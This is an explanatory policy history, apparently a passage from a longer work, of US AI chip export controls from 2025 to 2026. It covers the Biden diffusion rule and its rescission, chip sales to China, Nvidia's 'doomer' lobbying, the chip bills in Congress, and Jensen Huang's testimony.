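In late June 2026, the House Science Committee took up the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write the center's existing functions into law, raise its funding to $20 million and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it out of the Commerce Department altogether, because the department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with safety. A more ambitious draft bill by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan would authorise $100 million and let the center license private auditors of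 AI models. Developers would have to hire one of these auditors but would not have to follow its recommendations. The publication Transformer gave that draft almost no chance of passing in the current Congress, mainly because most Democrats objected to how far it would override state AI laws.

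## The AI diffusion rule and its rescission

A week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI diffusion rule. The rule mainly concerned chips, limiting how much advanced computing power American companies could sell to most of the world. It would also have given the AI Safety Institute a small part in regulation, helping to decide which AI models companies needed a licence to export. The rule took legal effect on January 13, 2025, but exporters had until May 15 to comply, and the Trump administration dropped it two days before that deadline.

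### Licences, caps and exceptions

Earlier controls had restricted sales of advanced AI chips only to listed places. The diffusion rule required companies to have a licence to send the chips to any country, but exceptions allowed most sales. Which exceptions applied depended on where the buyer was and where its parent company had its headquarters.

Companies from the United States and 18 allies could buy unlimited chips once they certified that they would not pass them on outside that group. The allies were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and ten members of the European Union. The most restricted group, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, was Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)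 kept its existing policy of normally refusing chip exports to them. Every other country, "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia" in the words of Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), had a cap on the chips it could buy.

BIS stated the caps in "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, then a standard chip for training large models, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. Switzerland's total cap for 2025 to 2027 was 790,000,000 TPP, equivalent to 49,899 H100s.

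A single buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP, or 1,699 H100s, in a calendar year without a licence. A Swiss university could therefore buy 1,000 H100s, about 15.8 million TPP, if it did not go through a distributor, and the chips would not count against the Swiss cap. A Swiss cloud company that ordered 10,000 would need a licence and would use up a fifth of the cap. BIS would normally approve such licences until the cap ran out and refuse them afterwards. If a chip were twice as fast, the limits would allow half as many.

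Trusted data-centre operators had a way round the national cap. If they met strict security standards, they could become "validated end users", whose allowances were separate from their host country's, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains. A "national" validated user could come from any country outside the embargoed group:

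| Buyer in a capped country | Limit in TPP | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small buyer, per year, no licence | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| All licensed buyers in the country, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| The same, if its government signed a security agreement | 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| One national validated user, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| One national validated user, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

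BIS chose the last two figures to keep such an operator's clusters about twelve months behind the size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

"Universal" validated users had to come from the United States or one of the 18 allies. They could build almost anywhere with a single authorisation, but could put no more than 25% of their computing power outside the allied group and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American operators also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) estimated that 7% would probably amount to hundreds of thousands of chips, so large cloud companies had plenty of room to build abroad.

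The rule also introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's executive order. Companies from allied countries could get an exception if they stored the weights securely, but BIS would normally refuse licences for buyers from elsewhere. BIS reasoned that anyone who stole the weights once could copy them indefinitely. The rule exempted open-weight models, as well as closed models weaker than the best open one, since thieves would gain nothing from stealing those. The AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department would help to judge which closed models were weak enough to be exempt. Foreign customers could still use any American model over the internet.

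### Why the Biden administration wanted it

Smuggling was the most concrete reason for the rule. BIS cited credible reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was needed. Officials also wanted to stop Chinese developers from training advanced models in data centres abroad, which would let them use chips they could not import. Finally, officials wanted the largest clusters to stay in the United States and allied countries, where theft was less likely, and the White House spoke of "keeping frontier training at home".

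Most of the dangers BIS described were ways a hostile government or a terrorist could use a powerful model, such as planning military operations, making biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer networks and watching whole populations. BIS relied on assessments by the intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security.

In the diffusion rule, BIS wrote that spreading AI in stages would give officials time to understand the risks of each generation of models, and developers time to find "safety mitigations", before the most advanced weights and largest clusters spread around the world. It also quoted an earlier Biden memorandum which warned that harm could occur "even without malicious intent". An AI safety researcher could have written either passage, but they take up only a few lines of a very long document about China, theft and diversion.

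### From Huawei to the diffusion rule

The legal basis for the rule was the Export Control Reform Act, which Trump signed in August 2018. In May 2019 his administration put Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on the Entity List, a blacklist that restricts American sales to listed firms. A year later the administration barred foreign factories from using American technology to make Huawei's chips. It also pressed the Netherlands to keep the most advanced chip-making machines out of China. Researchers from RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence think tank, began with the Huawei listing when they explained the diffusion rule on a Lawfare podcast.

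Biden's staff spent their first two years preparing broader controls, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), and Biden had approved them by early 2022. The October 2022 controls required a licence to sell China advanced AI chips or the equipment to make them. BIS argued that China would use them to modernise its military, design weapons of mass destruction and run mass surveillance. In October 2023 it tightened the technical limits and extended the licence requirement to more countries, including much of the Middle East. In late 2024 it created the validated status for data centres and extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need.

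These earlier controls rested on the judgement that even a small number of chips could help the Chinese military. BIS called the diffusion rule a "logical extension" of them, but officials were now worried about very large numbers of chips in countries that were not hostile. They therefore had to ration chips to friendly countries. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* suggests the rule may have been the most ambitious use of technology in statecraft in modern history.

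### Who shaped it

BIS did not name the people who drafted the rule. It described a year of study with the departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) also attributes the rule to a broad process across the government.

The origins of the wider chip strategy are better documented. Alan Estevez, who had spent most of his career at the Defense Department, took charge of BIS in spring 2022. Soon afterwards, two White House officials, Tarun Chhabra and Jason Matheny, briefed him over breakfast, according to the WIRED article *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*. Several former officials told WIRED that Chhabra's skill and determination were central to getting the strategy adopted. Estevez recalled arguing with him all the time, though WIRED reported that they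 agreed on the direction.

Open Philanthropy had funded both CSET, which Matheny founded, and RAND, which he later ran. Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who became Biden's special adviser on AI, had both worked at CSET. Chhabra now leads national security policy at Anthropic, so critics can fairly say that a small circle of people connected the funder, the White House and a company that supports strict controls. But Chhabra's job at Anthropic does not show what he wanted in 2022, and most people who shared his views on China had no connection to effective altruism.

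Lennart Heim of RAND was the researcher outside government most closely associated with the idea. He had earlier worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the British nonprofit that Senator Cruz wanted investigated, and had argued that governments could influence AI through computing power, because chips are physical objects that few companies can make. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim, 2025), a long explanation of the rule, appeared the day after the rule was announced. The timing suggests that Heim knew about the rule in advance, but the industry did too, since Oracle had attacked the plan more than a week earlier.

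RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, where Heim worked, relied partly on philanthropic gifts, and CNAS had also received grants from Open Philanthropy. Neither institution took a single position on the subject. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, from the same centre and with the same mix of funding, argues that Washington is wrong to see AI as a sprint to artificial general intelligence and should instead prepare for a marathon to spread AI. In April 2025, CNAS (2025) recommended making small purchases easy while keeping limits such as the caps on Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which it thought could overtake the United States.

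EA-funded institutions supplied several of the people and one of the main ideas behind the diffusion rule. No public record shows that their staff wrote the rule's text, although RAND staff had written part of the 2023 executive order.

### Complexity, allies and Huawei

Within hours, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, called the rule a "sweeping overreach" and a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret and without proper legislative review", as TechTarget reported. BIS had issued the rule without first asking for comments, as export law allows. But the White House cited ten months of talks with industry, Congress and allies, and BIS gave companies 120 days to comment before they had to comply. According to Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), Biden officials also said they had consulted the incoming administration.

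Oracle, which was building data centres around the world, warned that the diffusion rule would hand much of the market to China. Breaking Defense's *White House tries to tighten AI export controls amidst industry outrage* (2025) set companies' predictions of crippling losses against officials' claim that routine sales to allies would become easier. Each side was partly right. A hospital in Saudi Arabia, where the 2023 controls already required a licence, would have had less paperwork for a small order of chips. A hospital in Poland, which had needed no licence, would have had slightly more paperwork, and a company planning a huge data centre in Malaysia would have had much more.

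Much in the rule's text supports Finkle's complaint about complexity. An exporter had to know the buyer's headquarters, its ultimate parent, how much it had bought from every other seller that year, and how much was left under the country's cap. BIS also had to predict, three years ahead, how much computing power the best models would need. Rhodium Group thought some of the ratios and caps defied market logic and might become obsolete.

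Allies objected to their ranking. The list of 18 left out 17 of the EU's 27 members, including Poland and the Baltic states, which belong to NATO and are among Washington's strongest supporters in Europe. The European Commission protested on the day of the announcement. Although the EU is a single market, the rule would have treated data centres differently depending on which member state they were in. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) described a two-tiered world order that might produce the opposite of what its designers wanted.

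The most serious strategic objection was that countries short of American chips would buy Chinese ones. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* (2025) noted that Huawei's Ascend 910C reportedly delivered 60% of an H100's performance when running models rather than training them. Asked whether American controls would speed up China's drive for self-sufficiency, Estevez said, "They're doing what they want to do," according to The National's *US commerce official defends Biden's AI diffusion rules after Nvidia criticisms* (2025).

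In the short run Huawei had few chips to offer. Jeffrey Kessler, Trump's choice to run BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year and that most or all would go to Chinese customers. The objection is stronger over five or ten years, because a country that builds its data centres around one company's software tends to stay with it. Nobody could establish in 2025 whether the objection was right, and Nvidia had an obvious interest in its being accepted.

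### Was it doomer policy?

None of these objections depends on a view of effective altruism. Finkle did not mention it, and neither did BIS when it dropped the rule. David Sacks's public arguments during the week of the announcement were mainly practical. He said America would win by getting its partners to build on its technology. He also played down the risk of smuggling, arguing that AI servers are large and heavy and that an inspector could visit a data centre and count them.

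By the end of May, Sacks was also saying on his podcast, *All-In*, that the rule was part of an effort by effective altruists to bring the world's computing power under government control. This is a separate argument from the criticism that the rule was clumsy, because a rule's quality does not show whether the people behind it feared human extinction.

He had some evidence. The rule did, in principle, require a licence to export any advanced AI chip, and researchers with EA funding had spent years recommending that AI be regulated through computing power. The 10^26 threshold and the passage about safety mitigations came from the same thinking. Anthropic backed the rule in April 2025 and asked for a lower limit on purchases without a licence.

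Other parts of the rule fit his explanation badly. BIS placed no limit on what American developers could build or train at home, and it justified the rule partly by the need for the United States to stay ahead. Someone trying to slow AI down would have started with the leading laboratories, nearly all of which are American. The rule also let anyone publish the weights of an open model, however powerful, which is hard to reconcile with a fear that one dangerous model might end the world. Longtermists could still like the rule, because frontier training would be easier to monitor if fewer places could do it.

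Support also came from people with no such fears. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote with Anthropic's Dario Amodei in January 2025 in favour of strong chip controls. Clifford Chance thought the rule had bipartisan support, and Rhodium Group disliked its design but thought its goals "overlap neatly" with an "America First" AI policy. The most likely explanation is that China hawks and people worried about advanced AI both wanted the rule, and that several of its supporters in the government belonged to both groups.

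### May 13, 2025

Trump's officials had been considering a simpler rule, and on May 8 Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that they had apparently not made a final decision. Five days later the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rescission in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), which said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Kessler told his enforcement staff not to apply the rule and promised a replacement.

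The announcement loosened controls, but BIS also issued three pieces of guidance the same day. These warned companies about using Huawei's Ascend chips, about letting American chips train Chinese AI models, and about methods of diversion. BIS first said that using the Ascend chips anywhere in the world broke American law, then softened the wording to a warning about risks. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) noted the updated press release on May 16. A month earlier, the administration had tightened controls on China by requiring a licence for the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for that market.

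### The Gulf deals

Trump was in Riyadh on May 13, on a tour of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates with a large group of American executives. That day Nvidia announced that it would supply several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000 of its newest, to Humain, a new AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. AMD, a rival chip maker, announced a partnership with Humain worth up to $10 billion.

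The Emirati plan was larger. On May 15 the two governments unveiled a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. G42, an Emirati company that previously had ties to Huawei, would build it, and American companies would run much of it. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42.

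That is ten times as many chips in one year as the diffusion rule's basic cap allowed a country over three years, and each chip was several times faster than an H100. The comparison overstates how strict the rule was, because G42 could have applied to become a national validated user and American cloud companies could have used their 7% allowance. But the rule would have set terms for everyone in advance, whereas Trump could now offer chips to one government at a time in return for investment and security promises. Some Biden officials had also wanted leverage, so the rule doubled the cap for governments that signed an agreement.

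CNAS had singled out these two countries for continued limits two weeks earlier. The chips arrived more slowly than the announcements suggested. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each.

The Emirati deal raised a conflict of interest at least as serious as any involving RAND. The New York Times reported in September 2025 that MGX, an investment firm whose chairman also chaired G42, had agreed to use $2 billion of a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company owned by the families of Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. The investment became public two weeks before the chip agreement. The newspaper found no evidence that anyone had explicitly traded one for the other.

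### Eighteen months without a repeal

The promised replacement did not come in 2025. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* (2025) noted that BIS had only begun the rescission and had not given a timetable or said what would follow. The administration turned to promoting exports instead. In July Trump signed an order to get American AI systems and standards adopted around the world (White House, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*). In October a Federal Register notice (2025) asked for comments on how to run the export programme. CyberScoop's *Commerce setting up new AI export regime* describes a planned "menu of priority AI export packages" for allies.

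Meanwhile, the old rule remained in the export regulations. A copy that CustomsMobile last checked on August 26, 2026, still contains the instructions for counting chips against a country's cap. BIS was not enforcing them, but an agency can change its enforcement policy more easily than it can change a regulation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that companies were unsure which parts of the rule were still valid, especially those that had written earlier guidance into law.

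The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally rescinded the rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which says that nobody had ever enforced it. The rescission removed the caps and the control on model weights. BIS kept an exception for companies that make or store chips, as well as the worldwide reach of American controls over chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

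The same document introduced new restrictions. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, which is unusual for an export rule. Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) called it the first policy response to the scandal surrounding Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive.

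Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will give Chinese companies, or others based in embargoed countries, remote use of chips totalling more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance), or about 760 H100s. A small buyer could get far more each year under Biden's rule, but the new limit applies only to customers from those countries. Online shops and social media companies may still use the chips to recommend products and posts. The requirement addresses the offshore training that had worried Biden's officials, but more narrowly than his rule did.

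BIS also responded to smuggling by requiring licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to an American company. The licence requirements that preceded the diffusion rule apply again elsewhere, including in the Gulf. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) told investors that the big American cloud companies had won a "five-country carve-out". All five countries had been in Biden's capped group.

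## Chip sales to China and the "doomer" label, mid-2025 to 2026

In September 2025, Nvidia called the AI diffusion rule "doomer science fiction", almost four months after the Commerce Department had stopped defending it. By then the company was fighting a Senate proposal to give American buyers of AI chips priority over foreign ones. "Doomer" had been an insult for people who fear an AI catastrophe, but Nvidia was using it in an argument with politicians who were mainly worried about China.

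### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the export limits the Biden administration set in October 2023. Its total processing performance (TPP) is 2,368, about a seventh of the H100's, but it has a lot of fast memory, which makes it good at running trained models. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the chip to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use.

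Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made his case to Trump, and in July the company said officials had promised it the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, without selling them the best of it. In August Trump announced that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. The payment did not fit either side's argument very well, because it would not prevent military use of the chips, and harmless chips would not need a licence. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold few.

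On December 8, 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25%. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Its total processing performance (TPP) is almost seven times the H20's. On the same day, federal prosecutors in Texas announced that they had broken up a network that had illegally exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

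The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the decision into a rule in January 2026. It would review licence applications for China case by case if a chip's TPP was below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth was below 6.5 terabytes a second. The H200 fell within those limits, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips did not. Exporters had to certify that American customers would not face shortages, and could send China no more than half the volume they sold in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips in the United States before they went to China. Most of the chips come from Taiwan, so Trump could collect his 25% as a tariff when they arrived for testing.

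Sales took longer. In late January, China allowed three of its largest technology companies to buy H200s, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner. In February, Nvidia told investors that American officials had approved small amounts, but it had earned nothing from them yet. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that, by late November, documents showed the administration had approved huge chip sales to Chinese companies. American approval does not guarantee delivery, because Beijing also decides what its companies may import.

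### Nvidia against the GAIN AI Act

Nvidia was provoked by the GAIN AI Act, which Republican senator Jim Banks of Indiana wanted to include in the annual defence bill. Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025) describes the first version. To get an export licence, a chip maker would have to certify that American customers had been given the first chance to buy, that none of their orders were waiting, and that foreign buyers were not getting better terms. The bill covered any chip with a TPP of 2,400 or more, or with very fast memory, so the H20's memory alone would have been enough for it to be covered. Tom's Hardware interpreted the bill as banning exports of chips with a TPP above 4,800 to every country, though later reports described a rule about sales to China.

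In a statement on September 4, Nvidia called the diffusion rule "a self-defeating policy, based on doomer science fiction", and said nobody should revive it. The company described the new bill's supporters as "pundits feeding fake news to Congress about chip supply" and accused them of wanting to overturn Trump's AI Action Plan. That complaint was selective, because the plan promoted exports, but to allies, and also recommended tighter controls and location checks on chips.

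The two sides were more evenly matched on supply. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which backed the bill, said that "every advanced chip sold abroad is a chip the U.S. cannot use". Nvidia answered that selling the H20 had no effect on its supply of other chips. It acknowledged that cloud companies were renting out every H100 and H200 they had, but said it could still fill new orders.

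*Nvidia comes out swinging as Congress weighs limits on China* describes an unconventional lobbying blitz that Nvidia was running by October, with up to $50 billion in sales to China over the next year at stake. The campaign presented a Republican proposal as left-wing paranoia spread by "doomers", which shocked Republicans who supported the bill. Banks went on Steve Bannon's podcast to defend his "America First amendment" and said he didn't know how anybody could be against it.

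The Senate passed its defence bill with the provision included, but lawmakers removed it soon after Huang met Trump in early December. TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits* quotes him calling the act "even more detrimental to the United States than the AI Diffusion Act". The meeting may not have caused the removal, since White House officials had reportedly been urging Congress for weeks to drop the provision. But the January rule on the H200 included conditions about American supply that look much like the ones Nvidia had attacked.

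### The online campaign against the AI OVERWATCH Act

Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025. The bill would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to adversaries, much as it can with arms sales. It got little attention until January 15, when about a dozen conservative influencers began attacking it on X within a day or so of each other.

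Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill*, published by the watchdog group The Midas Project, compared the posts. Seven said the bill would "strip" Trump of power. Two contained the phrase "Democrats and their Deep State partners", and two had the same typo, a lowercase L in place of the I in "AI". Several blamed Democrats, although every sponsor was a Republican. One claimed the bill would "greenlight" chip sales to China, but it would give Congress a way to stop them.

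David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, reposted one of these attacks with the word "Correct". The post said that "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff were orchestrating the bill. Model Republic acknowledges that Sacks may have been agreeing only with the post's argument about presidential authority. None of the posts it quotes mentions doomers or effective altruists, though Laura Loomer, who had 1.8 million followers, named Anthropic's Dario Amodei as one of the bill's supporters.

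The similarities suggest that somebody circulated talking points, but they do not show who did or whether anyone paid. Several of the accounts had taken part in earlier campaigns linked to Influenceable, a firm that pays conservative influencers, but Model Republic says it does not know whether the firm was involved in this one. Nvidia was the obvious beneficiary and did not answer Model Republic's questions. Huang had openly opposed the bill, saying that export control belonged to the Commerce Department and that "one source in the government to enforce laws I think is plenty". Mast's committee approved the bill the following week.

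Huang returned to his theme in July 2026, warning the administration and other policymakers against "science fiction" fears about AI, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). Washington was then considering restrictions on Chinese open models as well as on chips.

### The bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act, which is aimed at smuggling, would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require that companies export advanced chips only if there is a way to check the chips' location. Companies would also have to report suspected diversion. The checks could include inspections as well as software. In one method, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres from the server. An operator in Beijing therefore could not pretend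 that its chip was in Singapore.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved this bill on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China. Legis1 gives the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reports that in July senators added it to a package of amendments to the next defence bill, along with the AI OVERWATCH Act and the MATCH Act. The technology industry opposed all three bills.

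Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) lists a fourth bill that lawmakers were pushing in November, the Remote Access Security Act. None of the bills had become law by December 3, 2026.

| Bill | What it would do | Where it stood |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Give American buyers first call on advanced chips | Dropped from the 2025 defence bill |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress block chip sales to adversaries; ban Blackwell-class sales to them for 18 months (two years in an earlier version) | Approved in House committee; proposed for the 2026 defence bill |
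| Chip Security Act | Require location checks and reports of diversion | The same |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict sales and servicing of chip-making equipment for China | The same |
| Remote Access Security Act | Help Commerce stop Chinese firms renting Nvidia chips abroad | Before Congress |
| Stop Stealing our Chips Act | Reward whistleblowers who report illegal exports | Passed the Senate unanimously |

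### Who wanted the controls

If "doomer" described the supporters of these bills accurately, their arguments should have been about dangerous AI. Most of them argued about China.

| Supporter | Main public argument |
|---|---|
| Jim Banks, Republican senator | American buyers should come first, and chips should not reach enemies |
| Brian Mast, Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, House Republicans | China is smuggling chips to catch up in AI |
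| Elizabeth Warren, Democratic senator | The Chinese military would use American technology |
| Matt Pottinger, former Trump adviser | Better chips would speed up China's military modernisation |
| Steve Bannon, former Trump strategist | "America First"; separately, the danger of superhuman AI |
| Anthropic | Chinese power, and time to develop AI carefully |
| CNAS, the Institute for Progress and other institutes with EA funding | Mostly China's military and America's lead in computing power |

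Huizenga said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances Chip Security Act* that the bill "directly supports" the recommendations in Trump's Action Plan. *Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft published by the House Rules Committee, opens by stating that American technology should be the foundation of AI around the world. Sacks had used almost the same argument against the diffusion rule. Microsoft endorsed the AI OVERWATCH Act, as did two think tanks, the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies and the conservative American Compass.

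Amodei fits Nvidia's description most closely. In January 2026 he compared selling these chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and he has argued that a lead over China would give democracies time to be careful. Bannon had signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence in October 2025, so he too had reasons involving both China and AI risk. Some groups worried about AI risk also lobbied for the bills, and a researcher with EA funding may well choose the argument about China because Republicans will listen to it. Nvidia could fairly say that the coalition included "doomers", but the coalition's Republican leaders had their own reasons, and Congress had been restricting China's access to technology since well before most members had heard of effective altruism.

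Like Nvidia, several of the supporters had money at stake. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, and Microsoft buys chips that Nvidia might otherwise sell to China.

### Chinese output, smuggling and dependence

Nvidia and Sacks argued that if China were cut off from American chips, it would build its own and sell them to everyone else. Chinese output gave this argument some support. BIS's head had told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, but Bloomberg reported that September that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. If each delivers 60% of an H100's performance when running models, as reports suggested, they would be equivalent to about 360,000 H100s. That is a large increase, but still much less computing power than the 500,000 newer Nvidia chips the Emirates would get in a year under their preliminary agreement with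 Trump's officials.

Supporters of controls replied that Beijing wanted self-sufficiency whatever Washington did, so Chinese companies would use Nvidia's chips until Huawei caught up and then drop them. China's behaviour fits that fairly well. Its regulators discouraged purchases of the H20, which China could nearly replace with domestic chips, and then let a few big companies buy the much better H200.

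Nvidia and the hawks could both cite China's continuing dependence on American technology, Nvidia as a market worth keeping and the hawks as a weakness to exploit. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on chips, not a lack of money. Reuters reported that in November 2026 Chinese AI companies were hurrying to rent Nvidia-powered computing abroad before Washington tightened the rules. That demand suggests that the controls were still hampering Chinese developers to some extent more than four years after the first ones were imposed.

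The evidence on smuggling became much stronger over the period. In June 2025 CNAS estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is too wide to show much more than that the trade was substantial. The criminal cases are better evidence. Sacks had said an inspector could simply count the servers in a data centre, but in the Super Micro case prosecutors alleged that the smugglers had set out dummy servers for inspectors to find.

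Smuggling could lead someone to conclude either that export controls are evaded too often to be worth their cost or that the government should enforce them properly. The Chip Security Act reflects the second view, and *Pass the Chip Security Act*, a conservative editorial in the Washington Examiner, supported it on that ground.

### Huang's resignation, return and testimony

In early November 2026, reports said that Jensen Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips and that the US government suspects of helping China obtain them. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Jensen Huang resigned on November 12. The same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a consensus was developing in Congress on limiting chip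 exports to China.

On November 23, Nvidia's board voted unanimously to reinstate Huang. *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the directors said input from the US government had made them confident he posed no national security risk. Huang later disclosed that Trump had called him twice during his absence and that Vice President Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

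House members questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours on December 1. Two days later, he told the Senate Banking Committee at a public hearing that he regretted to say he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling, which he had long denied.

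Huang told the senators that he had learned in 2024 of a government investigation into Megaspeed, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Nvidia's inspectors had got the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". Warren accused Huang of lying when he said publicly in May 2025 that there was no evidence of chips being diverted. According to Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, he replied, "It was not a lie," because he had believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips. He may have believed this, since an investigation is not proof, but he already knew about the investigation when he made the statement, and it gave him good reason for doubt.

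Huang maintained that Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them. He also promoted Fleet Intelligence, a new Nvidia system that helps locate its chips, roughly as the Chip Security Act would require. When Warren asked whether Nvidia had played down the risk of Chinese military use in its licence applications, Huang defended the company's view that China's military was unlikely to depend on American technology.

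Warren also said she wanted to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence", but she treated chips as a separate issue. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records her saying that, whatever people thought of AI regulation, she had not met an American of either party who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut".

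Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott had just backed the chip bills for the first time. Darrell West of Brookings thought Trump would have to sign a defence bill containing them because he wanted its military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple would pass as high as 65%, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). The Banking Committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick, to use if he did not appear voluntarily on December 17.

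## The "Doomer Industrial Complex" argument, autumn 2025

While Nvidia was calling China hawks "doomers", David Sacks used the word to explain why so many Americans distrusted AI. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of frightening people to get regulation that suited the company. In November he wrote that rich donors had paid for the fear through what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Together these accusations are the fullest form of the capture charge, because they cover the donors, a company and public opinion.

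### Clark's essay and Sacks's reply

The quarrel began with a talk by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, at a conference in Berkeley. He published the text on October 13 as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). Clark compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes are only clothes on a chair. But Clark wrote that people who look hard at AI find "a real and mysterious creature".

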